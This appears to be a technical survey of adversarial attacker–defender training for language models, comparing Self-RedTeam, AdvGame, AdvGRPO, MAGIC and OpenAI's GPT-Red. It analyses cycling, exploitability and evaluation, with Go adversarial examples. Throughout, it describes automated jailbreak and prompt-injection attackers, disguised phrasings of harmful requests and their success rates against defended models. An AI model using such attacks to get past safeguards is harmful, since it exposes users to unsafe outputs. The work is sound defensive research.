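*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues against both the shared model and the zero-sum rewards. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about safety. The paper's system, AdvGame, uses separate models for the attacker and defender. The attacker tries to get the defender to answer a harmful request helpfully or to deflect a harmless one, and gibberish counts as neither. A judge compares pairs of outputs, and both models learn from its choices at the same time, with a KL coefficient of 0.1.

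Each model being trained has a copy whose weights are a moving average of its own, and these copies, rather than the models themselves, write the attacks and replies used for training. When Paulus and colleagues removed the copies, attack success rose from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak and from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Stopping the attacker from improving raised the WildJailbreak figure only to 16.6%.

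The theory gives little support for concluding that averaging suppressed a cycle. Suppose that two players on $f(x,y)=xy$ respond to moving averages of each other's positions, with $\eta = 0.01$. Each average keeps 95% of its old value at each step, as AdvGame's decay rate of 0.95 suggests. The players' distance from equilibrium then doubles about every 420 steps, compared with 13,900 when they respond to each other's current positions, because the averages lag behind those positions.

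Paulus and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the averaged copies smooth out recent changes and stop the models from overfitting to them. AdvGame also returns these copies as its final models, so removing them changes both the training data and the model under test. The comparison can't separate the two effects.

### Taking turns in blocks

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) presents a third design, AdvGRPO. It uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each output against the model's other outputs for the same task. The attacker first trains alone against GPT-4.1. Then the attacker and a new defender take turns training, each for ten steps while the other stays frozen.

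On harmful requests, the defender's reward is one minus the attacker's main reward. The attacker also earns a reward for the quality of its prompts, and the defender earns one for helpful answers to harmless requests taken directly from a dataset. The attacker needs its head start because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Without the head start, the defender soon wins nearly every game and has little to learn from.

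On $f(x,y)=xy$, ten steps against a frozen opponent are equivalent to one step ten times as large. Players who alternate in ten-step blocks therefore stay on an ellipse as long as $10\eta$ is below 2, so the blocks alone would neither shrink nor widen a cycle. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried switching after every step. Average attack success on WildJailbreak was then 22.9%, compared with 21.8% for ten-step blocks, a smaller difference than the variation between random seeds.

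*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also trains two models in alternation. The models' rewards are zero-sum, except that the attacker earns an extra reward for correct formatting.

The published scores are hard to compare across systems because the test procedures differ. The table gives attack success on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests for the same defender, Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training.

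| System | Who ran the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Liu and colleagues | 86% | 49% |
| Self-RedTeam | Paulus and colleagues | 70% | 41% |
| AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | 70% | 9% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion-parameter attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 86% | 32% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 86% | 21% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because they come from the same tests. The last two rows suggest that training against a stronger attacker makes a defender safer. However, the defender that faced the larger attacker also answered fewer harmless requests that resembled attacks (89% instead of 96%).

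### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-Red on a much larger scale, using about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and learned to attack a varied group of defenders that were training at the same time. It can test drafts on a defender before submitting its final attack, and it scores only if that attack is valid and achieves its goal. The defenders score by resisting the attack and completing their original task.

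The attacker's and defender's rewards are often not exactly opposed. If a defender ignores an injection but fails at its task, neither side has done well. In games where a user directly tries to override a developer's instructions, the rewards are often symmetric, which brings these games closer to zero-sum.

In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against a group of defenders with different strengths encouraged it to find each one's particular weakness. When OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, the attacks it found against one often failed against others.

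After GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. The attacker was no longer learning, so no cycle of mutual adaptation could form. A slower cycle could still develop across releases if each new attacker trained against recent models and each new model trained on recent attacks. OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train several previous models. It reports that GPT-Red's success rate has fallen with every release, whereas a cycle across releases would eventually make an old weakness reappear.

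In a replica of a public prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. In the same kind of scenario, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version, failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

OpenAI also set aside some attacks and tasks for harder tests. In one, it trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. The model's success rate across these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to known injections in search results and function calls rose from 42% for GPT-5.1 to 91% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but resistance to jailbreaks was about the same as GPT-5.5's. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks, so the improvement seems concentrated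 in the kinds of attack it trained on most.

### How the designs compare with the recurrence theorem

The recurrence theorem assumes exactly opposed payoffs, players who learn simultaneously, no penalty for moving away from a reference model, and an equilibrium that gives every available action a positive probability. None of these systems clearly meets all four conditions.

| System | Opposed payoffs | Simultaneous learning | Pull to a reference model |
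|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Yes, apart from formatting and intent rewards | Yes, with shared weights | Yes, 0.01 |
| MAGIC | Yes, apart from the attacker's formatting reward | No, one side is frozen | Yes |
| AdvGame | No | Yes, on data from averaged copies | Yes, 0.1 |
| AdvGRPO | Partly | No, blocks of ten steps | Yes |
| GPT-Red | Sometimes | Yes, with many defenders | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks | No second learner | No | Not stated |

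Some of the departures from a zero-sum game don't change what the defender should do. If a reward depends only on the attacker's own prompt, we could subtract the same amount from the defender's score, making the game exactly zero-sum without changing either player's incentives. MAGIC's formatting reward and Self-RedTeam's reward for preserving intent are both of this type.

Sharing weights is a bigger departure from the theory, because the proof that volume stays constant assumes that each player's coordinates determine only that player's strategy. In Self-RedTeam, every update to the attacker also changes the defender, so the proof doesn't apply. We can't infer from this alone whether the model would cycle, settle or spiral outward.

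The pull towards a reference model is the clearest source of damping. In a game like matching pennies where a successful attack is worth 1 and a failed one 0, one lap of a small cycle takes about 12.6 time units. If the reference model chooses each action half the time, a pull of strength 0.01 shrinks the cycle by about 12% per lap, and one of strength 0.1 shrinks it by about 72%. These percentages don't carry over directly to Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, which scale their rewards differently, but they show that a weak pull can leave a visible cycle for many laps.

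### What the defender's equilibrium guarantees

Liu and colleagues motivate Self-RedTeam with a theorem that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe reply to every possible prompt. In the theorem, an unsafe reply scores −1, a safe reply scores 0 or more, and a refusal always counts as safe.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some prompt gets an unsafe reply from the equilibrium defender. An attacker who always sent that prompt would hold the defender's score to −1, so the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well. But the defender could then raise its score to at least 0 by refusing everything, and at an equilibrium neither player can improve its score by changing only its own strategy.

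An approximate version follows from the duality gap. Refusing everything scores at least 0 against any attacker, so if a pair of strategies has a gap of $\varepsilon$, the defender's expected score is at least $-\varepsilon$ on every prompt. If the players cycle with low regret, this bound applies to the time-average defender but not to the final checkpoint that the developer saves.

Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one. The theorem also covers only what the reward model counts as safe. They cite as encouraging evidence that the defender's harmlessness score settled near 100% during training, but that score was measured against the attacker it trained with. After training, an automated jailbreaking method called PAIR still succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model 11% of the time, and X-Teaming, which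 attacks over several turns, did so 66% of the time. Different judges scored these tests, but the model was evidently far from a state in which no attack works.

The proof also treats the defender's reply to each prompt as fixed. If the defender randomises, a Nash equilibrium guarantees only that its expected score on each prompt is at least the value of the game. Suppose that value is 0 and the attacker never sends a certain prompt. The defender could give an unsafe reply to that prompt half the time and a reply that scores 1 the other half, for an average of 0, and neither player would have a reason to change.

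Wen and colleagues close this gap by using the stricter concept of subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give a best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Since refusal always scores at least 0, no best reply can be unsafe. This guarantee is stronger, but it still depends on reaching the equilibrium.

### Why a defender who sees the prompt may not need to cycle

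In matching pennies, each player chooses without seeing the other's coin, but a defending language model reads the attacker's prompt before it replies. Paulus and colleagues observe that the defender's problem therefore splits into a separate problem for each prompt. The best reply to a prompt doesn't depend on how likely the attacker was to send it.

This removes the usual reason to cycle. If a defender stores a separate probability of replying safely to each prompt, that probability rises every time the defender receives the prompt, because the safe reply does better. It rises faster for prompts that the attacker sends often, but nothing pushes it down. Once the defender has settled on its best replies, the attacker faces a fixed opponent and can settle too. AdvGame also pulls the players towards their starting models, which makes each player's best strategy unique.

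Attack success can still rise and fall along the way. Suppose the attacker first relies on attack A. Success falls as the defender learns to resist A, rises when the attacker discovers B, and falls again as the defender learns to resist B. A graph of attack success could look like the start of a cycle, but it isn't one, because A never becomes effective again.

The argument requires a defender that can improve its reply to one prompt without making others worse, remembers what it has learned, and knows everything it needs to choose the right reply. Real models can fall short on all three.

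### When full protection costs too much

A language model replies after seeing the prompt, but its developer sets its weights beforehand and must use the same weights for every prompt. If the model has limited capacity, or if greater caution makes it refuse legitimate requests, the developer may have to choose which attacks to resist.

Suppose there are two attacks, A and B. The developer can harden the defender against either one at no cost, or against both at a cost of $c$. A successful attack costs the defender 1. Its losses are then:

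| Defender's choice | Attacker uses A | Attacker uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Harden against A | 0 | 1 |
| Harden against B | 1 | 0 |
| Harden against both | $c$ | $c$ |

If the attacker uses A and B equally often, the defender loses ½ on average by hardening against one attack and $c$ by hardening against both. When $c$ is below ½, the defender's only equilibrium strategy is to harden against both. The attacker may then use A with any probability from $c$ to $1-c$, since neither attack works. When $c$ is above ½, hardening against the more likely attack always gives a smaller average loss than hardening against both. The defender should switch unpredictably between hardening against A and hardening against B, and the game becomes a form of matching pennies.

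The penalty $c$ applies only to the defender. Like MAGIC's formatting reward, it depends only on the choice of the player whose payoff it changes, so the recurrence argument still applies.

Under the replicator dynamics, the effect of $c$ can be calculated exactly. Let $k$ be the probability of hardening against both attacks, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ the probabilities of hardening against only one. If the attacker uses A with probability $p$, hardening against A loses $1-p$ and hardening against B loses $p$. These average to ½ whatever the attacker does, so

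$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{k}{\sqrt{h_A h_B}} = \tfrac12 - c.$$

At $c = 0.3$, the defender's weight on full protection, relative to the other two options, grows tenfold about every 11.5 time units, and the defender settles on full protection. At $c = 0.7$, that relative weight shrinks at the same rate, and the players end up circling between A and B.

Suppose the defender no longer uses full protection and starts by hardening against A or B with equal probability, while the attacker starts by using A 90% of the time. Each cycle then takes about 16 time units. Attack success against the current defender ranges from roughly 30% to 70% and averages 50%. But an attacker who knew the defender's current probabilities could succeed 50% to 90% of the time, depending on when training stopped.

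Convergence is slow close to the threshold. At $c = 0.49$, the relative weight on full protection takes about 230 time units, or around 18 small laps, to grow tenfold. The defender will eventually settle, but a training run could easily end before then.

The threshold changes if the defender can resist more attacks without full protection. If there are $n$ equally damaging attacks and the defender can resist any $m$ of them at no cost, full protection is worthwhile only when $c$ is below $1-m/n$. If it can resist 95 of 100, switching is better even when $c$ is only 0.06. At that equilibrium, the attacker succeeds only 5% of the time. However, a deployed checkpoint that resists a fixed set of 95 attacks will fail every time against the other five once an attacker finds them.

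In language models, $c$ includes the harm from refusing legitimate requests and any loss of ability, and it can be substantial. After AdvGame training, a Llama model answered 70% of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, down from 99%. LifelongSA, another defence that Paulus and colleagues tested, cut attack success on WildJailbreak to 0.1%, but the defended model answered only 11% of the harmless lookalikes. However, OpenAI reports that training GPT-5.6 against prompt injections did not affect its normal capabilities. None of these figures measures the harm of a refusal in the same units as the harm of a successful attack, so we can't use them to determine which side of the threshold a system is on.

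### Forgetting and hidden intent

A defender with enough capacity can still lose its resistance to an old attack. Once the attacker stops using A, the defender gets no new training examples of it. Training against B may also change weights that the defender needed to resist A. The attacker can then return to A and start the sequence again.

Whether play converges or cycles can depend on how the defender forgets. In a simple model where resistance to each attack fades at a steady rate unless training refreshes it, the fading damps the cycles, so the attacker ends up using A and B equally often and the defender stays partly vulnerable to both. But if learning to resist B directly undoes resistance to A, the defender can't improve against both, and the game is matching pennies again.

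Keeping old attacks in the training mix should reduce this problem, much as frozen opponents did in AlphaStar's league. Some researchers have tried training defenders continually as attacks change. *CoDeL* (2026), for example, describes COPA, which updates a defender's preferences on a stream of adaptive prompt injections.

Hidden intent causes a different problem. A request for information about a poison might come from a worried parent or a would-be poisoner, and the right reply can depend on which. In AdvGame, the best reply depends on the original request and whether it was harmful, but the defender sees only the rewritten prompt and, as Paulus and colleagues note, has to infer the rest. Choosing the best answer to each prompt separately would therefore require more information than the defender they train has.

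A small example shows how this can restore the cycle. Suppose half of the original requests are harmful, and the attacker can phrase any request as X or Y. The attacker wants the defender to answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. If harmful requests usually arrive as X and harmless ones as Y, the defender should refuse X and answer Y. The attacker should then swap the phrasings, and the defender should respond by swapping its replies, after which the attacker should swap back.

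Let $g$ and $b$ be the probabilities that the attacker phrases a harmless and a harmful request as X. Let $a_X$ and $a_Y$ be the probabilities that the defender answers each phrasing. The defender makes the right decision with probability

$$\tfrac12\big[1 + (g-b)(a_X-a_Y)\big].$$

This has the same structure as matching pennies. One player controls $g-b$ and the other controls $a_X-a_Y$. One wants the product to be positive, and the other wants it to be negative. At equilibrium, phrasing gives no information about intent and the defender is right half the time. In some equilibria both players mix, so idealised learners can cycle.

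Real attackers have less freedom than in this example. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both penalise attackers for changing a request's intent when they rewrite it, and many harmful requests are hard to disguise completely. Harmless users also don't normally try to get refused. The example is more relevant to ambiguous requests than to obvious ones, and less relevant to prompt injections if the model can tell its user's instructions from text in an untrusted file.

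### What the training curves show

None of the training curves published with these language models establishes that the models cycled. Several curves rise and fall, but that could have other causes.

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's success declined while the defender improved. The curves are averages over three runs, which could hide cycling if the runs were out of phase. For example, three identical sine waves a third of a cycle apart would average to a flat line. The runs were also short, so even the curve for a single run might not show a full cycle.

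Paulus and colleagues reported large fluctuations when they trained AdvGame with GRPO, and much steadier rewards with their preferred method. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that GRPO could be stable. In their example run, rewards fluctuated as the two models adapted to each other, then converged after around 500 steps. This looks like damping, but it could also mean that the models had stopped discovering new strategies. The attacker tended to collapse onto a narrow set of approaches, and existing methods for preserving randomness did not solve this. Their comparison of design choices used only 300 steps per run, so the runs may have ended while rewards were still fluctuating.

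OpenAI's curve for one defender shows repeated dips in attack success. OpenAI explains that the attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. Simpler attacks tended to appear early and more complex ones later, as we would expect if the players were progressing through new attacks. To show a cycle, we would also need evidence that old attacks had started working again.

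Research on other kinds of agent has a similar problem. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) describes an attacker–defender game in which the defenders' survival time rises and falls during training, and attributes this to a continuous cycle of strategies and counter-strategies. In its example, the defenders learn to spread out, the attacker changes its formation, and the defenders learn to focus their efforts. But this sequence doesn't show the attacker returning to its original strategy.

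A flat curve is no more conclusive, because the defender's weaknesses can keep moving while its overall score barely changes. Suppose the hardening game is repeated for 100 independent pairs of attacks, each at a random point of the lap described above. Success on each pair would swing between 30% and 70%, but the average over all pairs would usually stay within about 3 percentage points of 50%.

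OpenAI also tested attackers from different points in a self-play run against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender. This wouldn't happen in the cycling version of the hardening game. There, an attacker that chooses A 90% of the time succeeds 82% of the time against a defender that usually hardens against B, but only 18% of the time against one that usually hardens against A. Half a cycle later, the attacker favours B and the two success rates are reversed.

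This is evidence against large cycles in that run, at least on the attacker's side. It comes from a controlled experiment on conflicting instructions with a smaller defender, not from the full GPT-Red training run. A steady rise in the attacker's general skill could also hide smaller cycles. The safety of the deployed model depends on whether defenders forget how to resist old attacks, which the comparison doesn't test because it only measures how well attackers still beat old defenders.

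## How to evaluate a system that may be cycling

Developers usually report a score for one checkpoint, the one they plan to deploy. The argument that this score can mislead has five premises:

1. The strategies are still moving when training stops.
2. Different points on their path have different weaknesses.
3. The developer deploys one checkpoint instead of the time average.
4. The evaluation leaves out the opponent that would do this checkpoint the most damage.
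5. Someone can search for that opponent after deployment.

A system can score well and still have a weakness that the evaluation missed, even if its strategies have settled. If they are still changing, which weakness it has depends on when training stopped, and further training may bring back an old weakness instead of removing the current one.

Most developers deploy one checkpoint and test it against a limited set of opponents. The kinds of training described in earlier sections differ mainly in whether the strategies keep changing and whether anyone looks for weaknesses after training.

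| Kind of training | Do the strategies keep moving? | Do later opponents look for weaknesses? |
|---|---|---|
| Undamped self-play, interior equilibrium | Yes, provably for idealised learners | Yes, in competitive games |
| Damped self-play, as in Ataraxos | Theory predicts settling, but nobody has shown it in Stratego | Yes |
| Self-play in Go | Possibly, while the programs are imperfect | Yes |
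| Preference training | Unknown, and a pull to a reference model damps any cycle | Rarely |
| Attacker and defender language models | Not established | Yes |
| Training on a finished attacker, as with GPT-5.6 | No cycle within the run | Yes |

On the matching-pennies orbit traced earlier, from $p=0.9$ and $q=0.5$, player 1's exploitability varies between 0 and 0.8, although their time-averaged strategy is at equilibrium. The first quarter of the lap takes about 2.0 time units, during which player 2's log-odds of heads fall by $\log 9$, or about 2.2, at a rate of $2(2p-1)$. So $2p-1$, which is player 1's exploitability in this quarter, averages about 0.55. By symmetry, the other quarters have the same average, so a checkpoint saved at a random moment has an expected exploitability of about 0.55. About one checkpoint in five scores below 0.3, so a developer who saves only one could easily get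 an unusually low or high score by chance.

### Why a recurrent system has no measure of progress

Developers often judge training by whether some measure keeps rising. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues prove that no continuous measure of the players' strategies can keep rising if the strategies are recurrent, meaning that they keep returning arbitrarily close to each point they have visited. Under this condition, a measure that never falls must stay constant.

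To see why, suppose that $h$ never falls but is higher at time $t_1$ than at an earlier time $t_0$, by an amount $\delta$. Then

$$h(x(t)) \ge h(x(t_0)) + \delta \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_1.$$

Because $h$ is continuous, its value is below $h(x(t_0)) + \delta/2$ at every point close enough to $x(t_0)$. But the path comes that close to $x(t_0)$ again after $t_1$, which contradicts the inequality.

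The lemma applies to exploitability, randomness of play and the win rate against any fixed set of opponents. The energy $G$ is consistent with the lemma because it stays constant along each path. The same argument rules out a weaker kind of progress, in which $h$ sometimes falls but its lowest future value keeps rising.

The lemma holds only if $h$ is continuous. Otherwise, on a path that never exactly repeats, we could define $h$ as the time since the start, which always rises. But two almost identical strategies could then have very different values, so $h$ would be a poor measure of how well either one plays. The lemma also doesn't cover measures that depend on history. For example, the number of different opponents a player has ever beaten can't fall, even if the player is cycling.

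Using the lemma in reverse, a developer can treat a steady rise as evidence against cycling only if the observations last longer than a cycle. Suppose the developer tests player 1 against an opponent who always shows tails. Along the orbit above, player 1's average payoff in this test rises from −0.8 to 0.8 during the first half of the cycle, then falls back. With a learning rate of 0.01, the rise lasts about 400 rounds, so a developer who stopped there would see only improvement.

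Nobody knows in advance how long a cycle will take for a neural network, and a large game can have several oscillations at different speeds. The observations need to last longer than the slowest cycle that matters. Even then, a steady rise in a measurement doesn't guarantee progress, because players' distance from equilibrium also rises steadily when they spiral outward.

### Testing against past opponents

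In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a more informative test for simulated evolution, which is to play the current individual against opponents from every earlier generation. A small orbit in matching pennies shows what a cycle would look like in such a test. Let $p=\tfrac12+r\sin t$ and $q=\tfrac12+r\cos t$. The current player 1's payoff against player 2 from time $\tau$ ago is

$$4r^2\sin t\,\cos(t-\tau) = 2r^2\big[\sin\tau+\sin(2t-\tau)\big].$$

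The second term averages to zero over a full lap, leaving $2r^2\sin\tau$. Player 1 therefore tends to beat versions of player 2 from less than half a lap ago and lose to those from the half-lap before that. The same formula holds for player 2 against past versions of player 1, so both players seem to be improving when tested against recent opponents.

Under the Euclidean rule the orbit is an exact circle, so the formula also works for large orbits once we convert $\tau$ to a fraction of a lap. With $r=0.4$, the average win rates are:

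| Age of opponent, in laps | 0 | ⅛ | ¼ | ⅜ | ½ | ⅝ | ¾ | ⅞ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current player's win rate | 50% | 61% | 66% | 61% | 50% | 39% | 34% | 39% | 50% |

A developer who tests each checkpoint only against the opponent from an eighth of a lap earlier would see a 61% win rate every time, equivalent to a gain of about 80 Elo points. Adding up the eight gains in a lap would suggest a 640-point improvement, even though the player ends the lap exactly where it began.

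Playing every checkpoint of one player against every checkpoint of the other would expose cycling. If the players are really improving, later checkpoints beat all earlier opponents, whereas cycling produces alternating bands of wins and losses in the table of results. Simione and Nolfi (2019) report that cycling has been the most common outcome in experiments on competitive evolution, with players repeatedly abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies.

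The test can still miss a cycle for several reasons:

- **Spacing.** If the checkpoints are exactly one lap apart, every average win rate is 50%, as it would be at equilibrium. If they are seven eighths of a lap apart, each seems worse than the last. Irregular spacing helps.
- **Timing.** When $p$ passes through one half, player 1 breaks even against every past opponent. The developer needs to test several current checkpoints, not just one.
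- **Sample size.** With $r=0.1$, the largest average margin is 0.02 points per game. It takes about 10,000 games for a margin that small to reach two standard errors.
- **General improvement.** Suppose growing skill adds $s\tau$ to the margin over an opponent from time $\tau$ ago, so that the total is $s\tau+2r^2\sin\tau$. If skill adds more per lap than about 1.4 times the cycle's peak margin, the current player beats every past opponent, although the cycle is as large as ever. The margin may still dip for some older opponents, so dips matter as well as losses.

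A developer can also retest old attacks, which is simpler than retesting against old attackers because it only requires storing prompts. If an attack worked, stopped working and now works again, that suggests the defender may be cycling. But saved attacks can't adapt, so a defender that blocks all of them may still fail against a slight variation. And if the defender is cycling, an old attack that fails today may work on next week's checkpoint.

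Even a perfect record against past opponents is limited evidence that a system will beat new ones. Simione and Nolfi distinguish progress against past opponents from progress against new competitors, and measuring the latter requires opponents from outside the training history.

### Training a new attacker

A more demanding test is to freeze the system and train an attacker against it. In mid-sized games, a program can compute the best response exactly, but in larger games a trained attacker is the practical substitute. The attacker's gain is only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better attacker might exist. For example, if player 1 shows heads 90% of the time, an attacker that has learned to show tails 70% of the time gains 0.32 points per game, while the best response, always showing tails, gains 0.8.

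A successful attacker therefore proves that a weakness exists, whereas a failed one may have been badly trained. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) shows how much an attacker's success depends on its settings. The study trained six defences for reinforcement learning agents and tested them against 432 attackers, each with different settings. Which attackers ranked in the strongest 5% differed greatly from one defence to the next. A developer who tunes an attacker against one system and reuses its settings on another could easily underestimate the second system's weaknesses.

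The type of attack matters too. Paulus and colleagues tested finished models against the attacker they had trained in AdvGame and three established attack methods: PAIR and TAP, which write readable prompts, and GCG, which searches for strings of text that need not make sense.

| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
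| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

AdvGame's defender was much harder to attack with readable prompts, which were the focus of its training. Against GCG, it did slightly worse than Self-RedTeam's.

A developer can test whether exploitability depends on the stopping time by training a new attacker against each of several checkpoints. In the orbit from $p=0.9$, the chance that three randomly timed checkpoints would all have exploitability below 0.3 is less than 1%. The checkpoint with the lowest measured exploitability may score low only because its attacker trained badly. Before deploying that checkpoint, the developer can train a second attacker against it from scratch to help rule this out.

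Attackers trained by the same team may share its blind spots, so outside attackers are also useful. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan opened a prompt-injection contest with \$300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that as attacks have become more technical, fewer people are able and willing to attempt them. If fewer attacks succeed in a later contest, this could reflect a change in the contestants as well as in the models.

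### The Go defences

The best worked example of these tests comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attacker that beats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, but loses to human amateurs. The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treats as safe, then captures the ring. Researchers call this a cyclic attack because of the ring's shape, not because of any cycling during training.

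*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added hand-built examples of the attack to the program's self-play. In the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of adversarial training, in which a defender and an attacker took turns learning. In the third, they trained a program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's.

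The table gives the attackers' win rates. "Visits" measures how much the defender searches before each move, and 64 visits are enough for KataGo's December 2023 network to play at a superhuman level.

| Defender | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
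| KataGo, December 2023 | Attacker with a new, non-cyclic trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

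More search usually helps the defender. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won 27% when the network used 65,536 visits.

The nine-round experiment shows how different tests of the same system can lead to different conclusions. Tseng and colleagues played every attacker against every defender. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier ones. A developer who retested a defender against only old attackers would have concluded that the defence worked.

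The new attacker gave the opposite result. Tseng and colleagues started it from an early version of the original attacker and gave it no access to the intermediate defenders. It used less than 5% of the final defender's training compute and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its results also illustrate the problem with lower bounds. The ninth-round attacker won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits, but the new attacker won only 4% at 4,096, which on its own might suggest that more search had nearly solved the problem.

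None of this is evidence that the players were cycling. Later attackers also tended to beat earlier defenders, so both sides seemed to improve against past opponents. A simple explanation for the defenders' improvement is that their training data still included games from all previous rounds. Nine rounds might also be too few to reveal a slow cycle.

These 2024 win rates predate the stronger networks that the KataGo project released in March and April 2026, so they don't measure how exploitable the newer networks are. In August, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported a claim by Ke Jie, a former world champion, that people can beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing badly. Ke said the method could work even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. His claim is consistent with the earlier attacks, but it is an anecdote from a livestream, without win rates against a named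 network.

### What GPT-Red's falling success rates establish

OpenAI tested one finished attacker, GPT-Red, against successive releases and reports that its success rates fell steadily. Using the same attacker makes the releases comparable, and the test is harder than replaying old prompts because GPT-Red tries out drafts on each model. The decline is evidence against a cycle in which weaknesses that GPT-Red can exploit return within a few releases. But the series on the competition replica runs only from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, so it provides little evidence about slower cycles.

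Another weakness of the GPT-5.6 result is that GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from the finished GPT-Red, which had no chance to adapt afterwards. The equivalent test in Go matches each defender against the attacker from the previous round. At moderate levels of search, the defender won that test in every round, but the same attacker would often beat it after further training.

The main results in OpenAI's paper on GPT-Red are missing a test with a new attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6. The paper does mention an experiment in which OpenAI trained attackers without letting the defenders learn. Those attackers became better against the defenders they had trained on and worse against others. GPT-Red's success rate may therefore understate what a specialised attacker could achieve against GPT-5.6.

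OpenAI's other tests suggest that the improvement extends beyond GPT-Red's usual attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted all but one of the human-written attacks in a dataset from the 2025 competition, and OpenAI attributes the exception to a grading error. One older technique, in which the attacker imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. However, people wrote the competition attacks for earlier models, so those attacks test for the return of old weaknesses, not for new ones. OpenAI says it has continued to find new threats as it scales up training.

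### Deploying a mixture of checkpoints

If a system is cycling, a developer could deploy several checkpoints and draw one at random for each game, just as a player can play the time average. In matching pennies, two checkpoints half a lap apart, such as $p=0.9$ and $p=0.1$, are enough to make an unexploitable mixture. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues similarly describe a full orbit as a set of strategies that is collectively unexploitable, although no point on it is better justified than the others.

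A mixture is never more exploitable than its members are on average, because an opponent's gain against the mixture is the average of its gains against the members, and its gain against each member is at most that member's exploitability. But a mixture can be more exploitable than its best member. Mixing $p=0.9$ with $p=0.5$ gives an exploitability of 0.4, while the $p=0.5$ checkpoint alone has an exploitability of zero. A developer who can measure exploitability accurately may therefore do better with one well-chosen checkpoint.

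When a rock-paper-scissors learner plays itself under the replicator dynamics, its distance from equilibrium, as measured by $G$, stays constant, so every checkpoint on the orbit is exploitable. A mixture of checkpoints covering a full lap still averages to the equilibrium, but the developer has to know roughly how long a lap is. In matching pennies, a mixture of checkpoints from only the half-lap when $p$ is below one half has an exploitability of 0.55.

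The developer can also choose the weights by testing each checkpoint against a collection of attackers and solving the resulting game. As in the double oracle method that Rudolph and colleagues tested, this protects the mixture only against attackers in the collection, so a new best response may still beat it.

Mixing checkpoints doesn't help if they all share a weakness. In the Go experiment, the ninth-round attacker could beat every defender from every round, even when the defenders searched deeply, so choosing a defender at random would still give the attacker an opponent it could beat.

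For language models, the benefit of mixing checkpoints depends on what the attacker knows and how many attempts it gets. Suppose one checkpoint resists only attack A and another resists only attack B. If the developer deploys just the first, an attacker who knows this can use B and always succeed. If the developer instead picks one of the two with equal probability for each conversation, B succeeds half the time. But an attacker who can start ten conversations then has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who doesn't know which attack works, and so picks one at random, succeeds half the time with or without mixing.

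A mixture also exposes users to every member's weaknesses, though to each one less often, so it is a poor choice if a single successful attack would be disastrous. The developer would have to test and maintain several models, and users might notice inconsistent behaviour. Mixing therefore makes most sense in repeated games with modest stakes, where the opponent can't tell which checkpoint it is facing.

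### Telling cycling from other problems

Most of these symptoms may have simpler explanations than cycling. A defender might forget how to resist an old attack, learn to resist only the attacks one attacker tends to use, or have had the same weakness all along. These problems can look alike on a graph of attack success, but they produce different test results.

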